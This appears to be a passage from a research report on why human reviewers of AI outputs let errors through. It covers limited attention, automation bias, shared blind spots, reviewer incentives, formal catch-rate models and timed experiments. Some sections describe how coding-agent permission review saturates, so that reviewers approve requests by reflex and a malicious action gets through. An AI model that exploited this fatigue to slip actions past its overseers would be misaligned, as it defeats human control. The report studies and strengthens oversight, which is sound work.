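# Human review of AI at scale: limits of reviewer attention and limits of reviewer independence

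## What human review is meant to do, and two explanations of why it fails

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, correct or reject an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. Welfare offices, hospitals, insurers and software teams use it, and regulators rely on it heavily. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, notes that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect their anomalies, and that NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations in its risk framework to define and document their oversight processes.

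Reviewers still let errors through, and there are two common explanations. One is that they have too little time for each case. The other is that they go along with the system, or with whoever wants the case approved, even when nobody is hurrying them. The difference matters because hiring more reviewers, the obvious remedy for a shortage of time, does not help if the new reviewers agree with the system as readily as the existing ones.

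### From the AI's output to the click

Checking an AI's grading of student tests is a very straightforward review task. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave this task to twelve people who had graded such tests themselves, in computer science or psychology. OpenAI's o4-mini model received the grading scheme and the answers and assigned points to each answer. The reviewers received a printed sample solution, the answers and the AI's points, and were told that university rules required a human check. They had 20 minutes to review two exercises with 41 answers each, or a little under 15 seconds per answer.

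To check one answer properly, a reviewer reads it, compares it with the sample solution, decides what grade it deserves and checks whether the AI's grade matches. Most participants began this way, and all four groups concluded that they could not review every answer like this. They then thought of quicker strategies, such as skimming or looking only at answers with zero or full points. When the groups designed their own review screens, two of them left out accept and reject decisions for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. Clicking it approves every grade the reviewer has not changed, including those nobody read.

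Now suppose that the AI gave full points to a wrong answer, and that the grade survived. Perhaps the reviewer never reached it. Perhaps the reviewer did read it, with the full marks already in view, and found it good enough. One participant who had concentrated on answers with full points reported feeling bad about taking points away, so reluctance is possible too. Or the reviewer did not know the material well enough. The finished mark sheet looks the same in every case. (The workshops were small and qualitative, so they show how people approach such a task and leave open how many errors slip past them.)

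### Neighbouring arrangements

Other arrangements are also called oversight. Under supervision during operation, the system acts freely while a person watches and can halt it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) describes a drift from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring a stream of actions ("on the loop") to reading a summary afterwards ("out of the loop"). Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are really about whether people mean approval or monitoring.

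An auditor reviews a sample of finished decisions. The audit may improve later decisions, but the sampled ones have already taken effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives 10% of logs as an example of a sample in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Similarly, EU rules bring qualified staff into content moderation on online platforms only after the automated decision, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, explains.

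Developers also pay people to compare or score a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. These raters may be just as hurried and deferential, but no benefit payment or code change depends on their approval.

A person's signature alone does not make a decision human. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as based solely on automated processing if someone routinely applies automated profiles without any influence on the result.

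### Counting what a reviewer catches

Judging whether a reviewer has useful influence takes more than one count. In a hypothetical example, an AI grades 1,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong.

| | Reviewer rejects or corrects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI output correct | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All outputs | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The other 60 are cases of overreliance, in which the reviewer agrees with the AI when it is wrong. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. It has to be reported with the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer changes or rejects,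 here 85 of 1,000, or 8.5%.

Organisations often have only the bottom row, since nobody has marked which outputs were wrong. That row is weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors, because someone who rejected 85 answers at random would have the same override rate and would catch, on average, eight or nine of the 100 errors. An override rate of zero is more informative. As Ghanem observes, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. To fill in the top row, an organisation needs to know the right answers independently, or to place known mistakes (seeded errors) in the queue and track whether reviewers catch them. The EDPS checklist suggests error detection rate and override frequency among other measures, and recommends injecting anomalies regularly.

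### The attention limit

The attention limit binds when reviewers miss errors because they have too little time or alertness for each case, so loosening the limit would change the result. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review capacity is bounded and grows slowly, while an open population of submitters can easily expand its output. If responsibility for the errors found falls on the reviewers or the deploying organisation, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. A temporary excess is less serious because reviewers can clear the backlog when volume falls.

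In the grading task, a reviewer who needs two minutes per answer can read only ten of the 82 in the time allowed. If the AI's errors are spread evenly, that reviewer will catch about 12% of them, even with perfect judgment. Choosing the ten well can help the reviewer catch more, which is why the participants looked for extreme scores.

Reviewers need alertness as well as time, and long hours use it up. Bainbridge, a psychologist, cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So a developer who answers a coding agent's permission requests all day may have plenty of time for each one but too little attention, and the remedy in that case is shorter sessions.

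### Three ways to lose independence

The independence limit applies when reviewers have enough time but their judgment still follows the system's answer or the wishes of whoever wants approval. This can happen in three different ways.

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may be biased by it in two ways. Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen on a later judgment, whoever gave it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely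 to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. Limited attention can explain the finding about effort, but it explains the finding about attitudes less easily, since liking AI does not make the task longer.

Complacency is the failure to check closely because the system has usually been right. It is hard to assign to either explanation, because the complacent reviewer seems inattentive but has time to check more closely. Ghanem, drawing on older research by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices, resists training, and lessens when the system's reliability varies. If more time does not fix it, it belongs with the limits of independence, because how closely the reviewer checks depends on the system's reputation.

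A reviewer can also lose independence without looking at the AI's answer, if the person who pays or judges them wants approval. For this reason, IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports, for example, that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme had the power to stop automated debt notices, but that their targets rewarded the number of notices sent.

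A form can also give reviewers an incentive to accept recommendations. The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should consider next and what action to take. Privacy International, a campaign group that studied disclosed documents about the tool, found that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, quotes the Home Office's reply that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true. An official with a long backlog and no target for acceptances still has a reason to accept, because writing explanations takes time. This incentive works through the shortage of attention, so the case involves limits of both reviewer attention and reviewer independence.

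Finally, the reviewer may simply make the same mistakes as the system. Ghanem gives this a precise form, borrowed from work in the 1980s on why separately written programs fail together. Let b be the chance that the AI errs on a given case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. If the two fail independently on each given case, the share of all cases in which an error escapes is

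P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the reviewer is weak on the same cases as the AI. Say half the cases are easy and half hard. The AI errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, 10% on average. The reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy cases and 70% in hard ones, 40% on average. Multiplying the averages suggests that 4% of cases go out wrong. The true figure is 6.4%, because the AI's errors pile up where the reviewer is weakest. Put differently, the reviewer misses 64% of the AI's own errors but only 40% of errors scattered evenly over the cases. Ghanem proposes the ratio of two such miss rates, here 1.6, as a measure of lost independence; a ratio of 1 means that the pair is independent.

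On this view, independence is a property of a reviewer and a system together, so the same reviewer may be a good check on one system and a poor check on another. Seeing the AI's answer can also raise the ratio, because the reviewer then temporarily shares the AI's blind spots.

### The ability limit

A rival to both explanations is an ability limit, where the reviewer could not recognise the error even with time and without having seen the system's answer. The worry goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the rest and take over when something goes wrong. But skills deteriorate without use, and the operator has to take over in unusual situations, which demand more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators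 who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study consistent with this worry, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after some months of AI support.

Her other argument applies even when the monitor's skills are not rusty. If an organisation installs a computer because human judgment is inadequate for a task, a human who disagrees with the computer has no good way of telling who is right. The monitor, Bainbridge wrote, "has been given an impossible task." A capable person who lacks information has the same problem, so the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an association of data protection authorities, insists that the overseer have access to everything relevant to the decision.

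Shared mistakes and missing ability are hard to tell apart, because either can make a reviewer miss an error even with unlimited time and when working from scratch. A reviewer who lacks the ability misses seeded errors and the AI's own errors alike, while one who shares the AI's blind spots misses mostly the AI's own. Seeded errors can reveal this difference only if they are about as hard to catch as the natural ones, which is difficult to arrange. Bainbridge also worried that an operator who encounters too many artificial failures will stop trusting the system.

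### What each explanation predicts

When attention is the limit, giving reviewers more time per case, or fewer cases, raises the share of errors they catch. When independence is the limit, extra time changes little, and the remedy depends on why the reviewer isn't independent. If the AI's answer sways the reviewer, it can be hidden until they have recorded their own (judgment-first review). If the reviewer's employer has a stake in approval, the reviewer can be moved to an employer that doesn't. If the reviewer shares the AI's blind spots, another reviewer or a mechanical test with different ones can help. When ability is the limit, only more skill or better information will help.

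Ghanem states two of these predictions so that an experiment could refute them, but the paper reports no experiment. The first is that reviewers should fail in more of the same cases as the machine when they see its verdict before recording their judgment than when they see it after. If the order makes no difference, the claim is wrong. The second is that, at high volume, auditing a sample of tightly bounded automatic actions should catch more errors than having reviewers approve every action, unless those reviewers still catch the same share of errors as volume rises.

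Tests of these predictions can be hard to interpret. Judgment-first review makes people do the whole task themselves, and a higher catch rate may come from the added work, so a fair comparison has to give reviewers the same amount of time under both methods. A finding that extra time doesn't help can also mislead. If an answer takes two minutes to read, increasing review time from 15 seconds to 30 doesn't show whether reviewers are deferring. Warning reviewers to be suspicious can raise the catch rate merely by making them reject more of everything, which can be detected only by measuring the false rejection rate.

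The limits can also occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. According to the EDPS, excessive workloads and insufficient training made this difficult, and managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides. Any of these three limits could explain a low override rate in such an office. To learn which one mattered most, someone would have had to reduce caseloads in some offices, give advisers more training in others, and remove managers' restrictions on overrides in a third group.

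## Models of a reviewer's time, effort and deference

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day, a proper check takes five minutes, and each reviewer can spend six hours a day checking. Reviewing everything properly would take about 833 hours of work a day, or 139 people. An organisation with 35 reviewers can check a quarter of the outputs properly, or have them look at every output for about 75 seconds, which is enough time to catch an error visible at a glance but far too little to open a file and compare figures.

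A more accurate AI doesn't by itself reduce the work of checking its outputs, because nobody knows which ones are wrong until someone has checked them. It may not reduce the number of errors that get through either. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Human inspectors also miss rare targets disproportionately often, so the few errors that a good system still makes may be the hardest to catch. If a person remains accountable for the result, someone also has to verify the work of any second AI that does the checking.

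### When more review makes review worse

This arithmetic assumes that a reviewer's three-hundredth check of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption in a model of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code and pause for permission before risky actions. It compares two filters, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The reviewer with five requests reads each one carefully. The reviewer with five hundred is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and clicks "Approve" out of habit, so a later malicious action gets through.

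Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest tenth of actions includes 80% of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer who sees only that tenth catches 70% of the dangerous actions in it. That reviewer stops 56% of all dangerous actions. If the filter instead sends every action, and the reviewer tires as a result, the share stopped might fall to 30%, even though a person has reviewed every action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* has no evidence on how quickly real reviewers tire, because its results come from modelling without human participants.

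In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure oversight saturation. The volume of agent activity overwhelms the reviewers' attention, and they start to over-trust the system and approve repeated requests by reflex. This can set in unnoticed long before any particular error gets through. Their main remedy is a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

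Reid and colleagues treat automation bias as one effect of high review volume. If they are right, a shorter queue should make reviewers more independent as well as more attentive, and the two problems partly share a cause. If reviewers defer for some other reason, such as the system's good record, they will keep deferring even when the queue is short.

### A formula for the catch rate

An illustrative formula, which comes from no published study, helps to keep the explanations apart:

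catch rate = e × s × i

Here e is the share of cases that the reviewer actually examines, and s is the reviewer's unaided ability to see an error in a case they examine. The last factor, i, is the share of that ability that remains when the reviewer has seen the AI's answer and is under pressure to approve. Suppose the reviewers in two processes both have s = 0.8. Reviewers in process A examine few cases but judge them independently, while reviewers in process B examine nearly all cases but mostly go along with the AI.

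| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined (e) | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Independence (i) | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Catch rate | 18% | 18% |
| Catch rate if e doubles (up to a maximum of 1) | 36% | 20% |
| Catch rate if i becomes 0.9 | 18% | 65% |

Processes A and B have the same catch rate, so a manager who measures only that can't tell them apart. But doubling the number of reviewers doubles the catch rate in A and adds only two percentage points in B. Protecting reviewers from the AI's influence more than triples the catch rate in B but doesn't change it in A, where reviewers already judge independently. Better training would help both a little, since even perfect ability (s = 1) would raise each catch rate only to 22.5%.

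Because the factors multiply, a 10% increase in any of them raises the catch rate by 10%. "The limit" is the factor with the most room to grow. In A, e could quadruple, while in B it can rise by only a ninth.

The formula assumes that the examined cases contain errors at the same rate as the rest, so a reviewer who is good at picking suspicious cases will catch more errors than it predicts. It also treats e and i as separate, although a long queue might lower both. On one account of anchoring, people adjust away from the first answer they see and stop too early when short of time. More time would then raise i as well as e.

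### Whether checking is worth the effort

Reviewers with enough time may still leave cases unexamined, because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. In a simple model, a reviewer checks a case only if

q × L × d > c

where q is the probability that the AI's output is wrong, L is what the reviewer personally loses if an error gets through, d is the chance that a check would reveal it, and c is the cost of checking. Let q be 1%, L $100 and d 0.9. A check then saves the reviewer $0.90 on average. If it costs $2 of effort (five minutes at $24 an hour), a self-interested reviewer approves without looking.

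*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a list of code changes as a cost-benefit decision. It argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for a reviewer who means to be careful, once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites research on overreliance in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort (a lower c) or when the consequences of an error were more salient (a higher perceived L).

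If a missed error costs the organisation $5,000, each check saves it $45 on average for the same $2 of effort. The organisation therefore wants every case checked, even though the reviewer has no reason to check any.

Better AI widens this gap. For checking to be worthwhile, the reviewer's personal loss has to exceed about $222 when 1% of outputs are wrong, and about $2,222 when 0.1% are wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis in which Bastani and Cachon similarly find that the compensation needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI accuracy improves. It adds that even motivated supervisors run out of capacity, so higher pay solves only part of the problem.

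Seeding outputs with known errors is a cheaper way to make checking worthwhile, because it raises q. If 10 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and the organisation adds about 31 seeded errors, the error share rises to roughly 4%. If missing a seeded error costs the reviewer the same $100, a check is now worth $3.60, which is more than it costs. The incentive depends on reviewers being unable to tell seeded errors from natural ones. Otherwise they can look for the seeded errors and ignore the rest.

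Under this model, effort should change suddenly. Raising the reviewer's loss from $50 to $100 has no effect in the first example, but raising it past $222 makes checking worthwhile in every case. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, found such a change, although its reviewers were AI models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts by another AI and could look up the sources line by line, with nine lookups covering everything. When the experimenters fixed the number of lookups, it caught 32% of defective drafts with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it knew the true probability of a defect and chose the number itself, it used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its 120 reviews. The switch came somewhere between a 2% and a 5% chance of a defect.

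In the formula's terms, this reviewer's problem lay entirely in e. In a further experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. People may well behave differently, and the paper states explicitly that the test has no direct bearing on them. The language model "does its prompt's arithmetic," as the paper puts it, but people get bored and can look at a wrong figure without registering it.

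In the effort model, a low e can reflect either an attention limit or complacency, which belongs with the limits of independence. Attention is the limit when c is high because five minutes spent on one case are five minutes taken from the next, and a shorter queue then lowers c. But if c reflects tedium, or q is so low that no check seems worth making, the reviewer is complacent and will use any extra time for something else. Cases go unexamined either way, so a time log would not distinguish the two.

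### Why a better AI can lead to worse decisions

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this reasoning into a formal model of hiring. A candidate is either good or bad, and the recruiter's prior probability that the candidate is good is p. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. (This s has nothing to do with the ability factor above.) Good candidates tend to get high scores, with density a·s^(a−1), and bad ones low scores, with density a·(1−s)^(a−1). The number a measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows the score becomes a perfect guide. By Bayes' rule, the recruiter who sees the score should believe that the candidate is good with probability

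P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can then follow the AI or investigate. Investigating always gives the right answer but takes effort worth C, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. It is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1−C, where the AI leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter investigates less often.

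The table below works this out for a case where half the candidates are good and C is 0.1.

| AI's accuracy alone | Cases the recruiter leaves to the AI | AI errors caught | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure noise) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 96% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 79% | 0.7% |

Improving the AI from 75% to 87.5% accuracy makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter leaves too many cases unchecked. Further improvement makes the decisions better again, because the AI makes so few mistakes that the lack of checking hardly matters. Dell'Acqua proves that such a U-shape in joint accuracy can occur. In this example, the catch rate keeps falling as the AI improves, so an organisation could see its overall results get better while its reviewers become less and less useful as a safeguard.

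The recruiter is behaving sensibly throughout, because each time the AI improves, the effort saved matters more to them than the extra mistakes. A firm that cares only about correct decisions might therefore prefer the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua tested this in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

A second theorem in the paper shows that recruiters who underestimate the AI make better joint decisions, because their distrust leads them to investigate cases where they would otherwise have accepted its judgment unchecked. This result assumes that investigation always gives the right answer. A real recruiter can investigate, reach the wrong conclusion and overrule a correct AI, in which case distrust does harm. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic, and expects that without it joint accuracy would follow a J-shape, still dipping as the AI improves but then rising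 above where it started.

### When deference is rational

Even when effort is not an obstacle, a reviewer who has examined a case and disagrees with the AI may be right to defer. Suppose the AI's yes-or-no answers are right 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 cases, they will disagree about 2,300 times, with the AI right in about 1,900 and the reviewer in about 400. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore defer whenever they have no special reason for confidence in a particular case.

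If the reviewer always accepts the AI's answer, all 500 of the AI's errors go through. The catch rate is zero, and the organisation gets the same decisions it would have got without a reviewer. Nobody has been careless or biased, and the reviewer has made as many correct decisions as a simple choice between two answers allows.

When a reviewer silently defers to the AI, the information in their disagreement is lost. The 2,300 disputed cases contain 400 of the AI's 500 errors, so a more thorough second check of those cases, fewer than a quarter of the total, could find most of the errors. That check is possible only if the process records what the first reviewer thought before deferring. If it does, even a reviewer who is worse than the AI can be valuable.

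Deference also stops being rational when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If the reviewer in this example rejected the output at every disagreement, they would stop 400 errors and wrongly block 1,900 correct outputs. This is worthwhile if letting an error through is more than 4.75 times as bad as blocking a correct output, which is easy to imagine for a command that deletes a database and harder to imagine for a film recommendation. Reviewers may also know something that was not in the AI's input. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient, for example, should not defer merely because the AI is more accurate on average.

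These conditions concern the consequences for the organisation or for the people the decision affects. The reviewer may face different consequences, as with the Home Office tool that requires an explanation only for rejections. Reviewers also have a personal reason to defer if nobody blames them for a mistake that the AI made first.

### Evidence that people can defer too little

Real people may not follow the AI as readily as these models suggest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a method that doesn't require knowing why reviewers make mistakes. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that, for example, statements rated 70% are true 70% of the time. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. V(x) reflects the combined effect of the person's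 skill, effort and bias.

An organisation can compare V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is the larger of x and 1−x. If the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, automatically accepting it will be right 90% of the time. If people who see that estimate are right only 85% of the time, involving them lowers accuracy. A perfectly rational person would never be less accurate than the AI alone, because they could always copy its answer, so people who are less accurate are giving the AI too little weight.

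The researchers estimated V(x) in an online experiment in which 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance of a larger prize. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI.

That average combines very different cases. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they added information. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it. Their typical mistake was overruling the AI when it was right. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information, and hardly at all to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

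Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. But this reduced their accuracy only modestly, and on average people did about as well with the AI's exact estimate as with a blurred one. These results therefore don't support giving people a weaker AI or hiding its confidence.

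A second experiment compared several ways of dividing the work. People were right 68.9% of the time with no AI estimate and 72.3% of the time when they saw the estimate for every statement. The best arrangement, which was right 74.9% of the time, let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, with the estimate in view. Hiding the estimate from people in that arrangement made almost no difference (74.7%). Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would do only negligibly better than the AI alone.

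These results count against any general claim that people who see an AI's answer will go along with it. But the participants were members of the public checking encyclopaedia facts for small rewards, and a benefits officer with a backlog has different reasons to agree. V(x) measures overall accuracy, so someone who blindly accepts every statement that the AI rates 90% likely to be true scores 90% on those statements while catching none of the false ones. It also combines effort, skill and deference in one number, so it can show that a reviewer adds nothing without showing what to fix. The participants worked at their own pace, so an organisation that doubled its reviewers' caseload would have to estimate V(x) again.

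### The objection that deference is a form of inattention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give the main theoretical reason to doubt that looking at a case and judging it independently are different things, as this report has treated them so far. They reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and argued that the two overlap, with attention central to both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They argued that automation bias, though it looks more like an error of judgment, depends on similar attentional processes.

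A loan officer might spend five minutes on an application that the AI has recommended for approval, look at a payslip that contradicts the stated income without taking it in, and approve the loan. Judged by a time log, the officer examined the case, so the failure looks like a low i. But the officer didn't attend to the evidence that mattered, which suggests a low e. If most deference works like this, the formula splits one process into two factors, and there may be no clear answer to which of them is the limit.

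Separating the errors by type helps only partly. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to automation that worked correctly, then had it fail for the first time. It gave either wrong advice, which they associate with automation bias, or no advice, which they associate with complacency. A reviewer of medical summaries could meet both kinds of failure, since a summary may give the wrong dose or leave out an allergy. Reviewers might be much better at catching one than the other, and it would be useful to know which. But a shortage of attention could still cause either mistake.

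The objection is strongest as a claim about the reviewer's thinking. It is weaker against a distinction between remedies, because how much attention a reviewer has and where they direct it can change separately. Giving the loan officer ten minutes instead of five increases the amount, but an officer who trusts the AI may spend the extra minutes formatting the letter. Asking the officer to estimate the applicant's income before seeing the AI's recommendation adds no time, but it directs their attention to the payslip.

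Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks suggests that taking other work away from reviewers would reduce their deference somewhat, even if they still see the AI's answer first. This would be less likely if the limits of attention and independence were strictly separate. If reviewers with a single task and plenty of time keep approving the same errors, trust in the system is a better explanation than overload.

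## Experiments that change how much time reviewers have

The obvious way to test the attention limit is to give similar people different amounts of time and count how many of the AI's mistakes they accept. If they lack only time, unhurried people should catch most of the mistakes that hurried people accept. Several teams have tried this, usually online and with cases that take from a few seconds to a minute and a half.

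### Prescribing medicines to aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants had to work through the logic rather than rely on prior knowledge. One medicine was best, a second worked but treated fewer symptoms, and the others were wrong. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best answer earned half a point, so the AI's accuracy was 70%.

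Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Two clocks on the screen created time pressure, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, then ran into negative numbers, but it never cut anyone off. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance when it matched the AI's and was wrong or second-best.

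In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the clocks. When the AI's answer came first, overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = 0.13). When participants answered first, it was 37% without the clocks and 42% with them. These results are weak evidence that time hardly matters, because people who had been through a timed block kept working at nearly the same pace after the clocks disappeared, so many of the untimed blocks were hurried too.

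The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with the clocks or without them.

| | Overreliance without / with clocks | Seconds per puzzle without / with clocks | Score without / with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 41% / 59% | 76 / 41 | 77% / 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% / 44% | 79 / 55 | 79% / 76% |
| No AI | – | 86 / 44 | 66% / 51% |

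This time the clocks raised overreliance by 18 percentage points among people who saw the AI's answer first (p = 0.008), so a shortage of time does make people accept more bad advice. This group also overrelied clearly more than the other group that saw AI advice when the clocks were present, though the two groups' rates were too close to tell apart without them (41% and 36%). This fits the account of anchoring in which people adjust away from the first answer they see, and stop adjusting too soon when hurried.

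Almost none of this shows up in the scores. Under time pressure, participants who saw the AI's answer first became almost twice as fast and lost only three points of accuracy, because following an AI that is usually right is usually a good idea. A manager who tracked speed and overall accuracy would have considered the time pressure a success.

Deference to the AI can't explain all of the remaining 41%, and the experiment can't show how much it does explain. Participants without clocks were still told to treat as many patients as possible, and the best performer in each group won $3. Half of the flawed recommendations were second-best medicines that would have worked, which made them easy to accept after a quick check. Some participants would also have chosen the same medicine without advice, since people working alone and without clocks scored only 66%.

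Another result does point to causes besides time. A further group saw the AI's answer first on some puzzles, later on others, and not at all on the rest. Without the clocks, this group overrelied more on answers shown first than people who saw the AI's answer first on every puzzle did. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, which earlier researchers had also observed. The group had just as much time available but chose to spend less of it on the puzzles where the answer came first (60 seconds against 76).

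Some people also overrelied on the AI consistently more than others. In the second experiment, those who overrelied most in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the last ten, both with the clocks and without them. But each person worked under only one of the two conditions, so this doesn't show that the same people defer whether or not they are hurried. The first experiment is more relevant to that question, but its results were mixed. Overreliance in a first block with clocks predicted overreliance in the later blocks, but overreliance in a first block without clocks did not. The second comparison included only 41 people, so it may have missed a weak relationship. Another possible explanation is that hurry changes who overrelies as well as how much.

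### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, set the time for each case directly. They asked 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, using ten facts about the student and a prediction from a simple statistical model. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. The experimenters then seeded errors in eight of the next 36 cases by reversing correct predictions. Each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. This removed one of the usual reasons for agreeing with the AI, which is to save time.

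Participants rejected 48% of the seeded errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25, so the extra 15 seconds eliminated over a third of the misses. Because there were so few participants, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

In the other 28 cases, by contrast, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The overall accuracy that Rastogi and colleagues report implies that the AI was wrong in seven of these cases. Even if every disagreement had fallen on one of those seven, participants would have caught only about 40% of the model's own errors, and there is no sign that they caught more with more time. The seeded errors were evidently easier to spot. An organisation that tested its reviewers with seeds like these might conclude that slowing the queue works, while the errors it worries about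 kept getting through.

A second experiment, with 479 people, comes closest to separating time from deference. The researchers gave the AI only seven of the ten facts, so that people had something to add. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per case. Another group saw the AI's prediction and had 25 seconds when its confidence was low. On the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its prediction.

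Both groups had the same time for these cases. People who saw the AI's prediction missed 62.5% of the errors. Judging by the first group, which worked unaided, they would have missed about 38% of the errors anyway. So roughly three-fifths of their misses came from the difficulty of the task and two-fifths from seeing the wrong answer. In the formula from the previous section, s is 0.618 and e × i is about 0.61.

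Extra time made almost no difference on these errors. A third group, which had 17.5 seconds for every case, was right 36.4% of the time, almost as often as the group that had 25 seconds. Participants who had 25 seconds and also learned that the AI's confidence was low were right 43.8% of the time, still much less often than people who never saw the prediction.

The participants may have been rational to defer to the AI, since the experimenters had told them it was 85% accurate, although it was actually right about 60% of the time.

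On cases the AI got wrong with high confidence, people working alone were right 29.8% of the time, far worse than a coin toss. Presumably the facts that had misled the model misled them too. Giving reviewers more time with the same facts, or hiding the AI's answer from them, seems unlikely to help much in such cases.

### Pathologists and a countdown

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested professionals, who might be harder to sway. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred before it ended.

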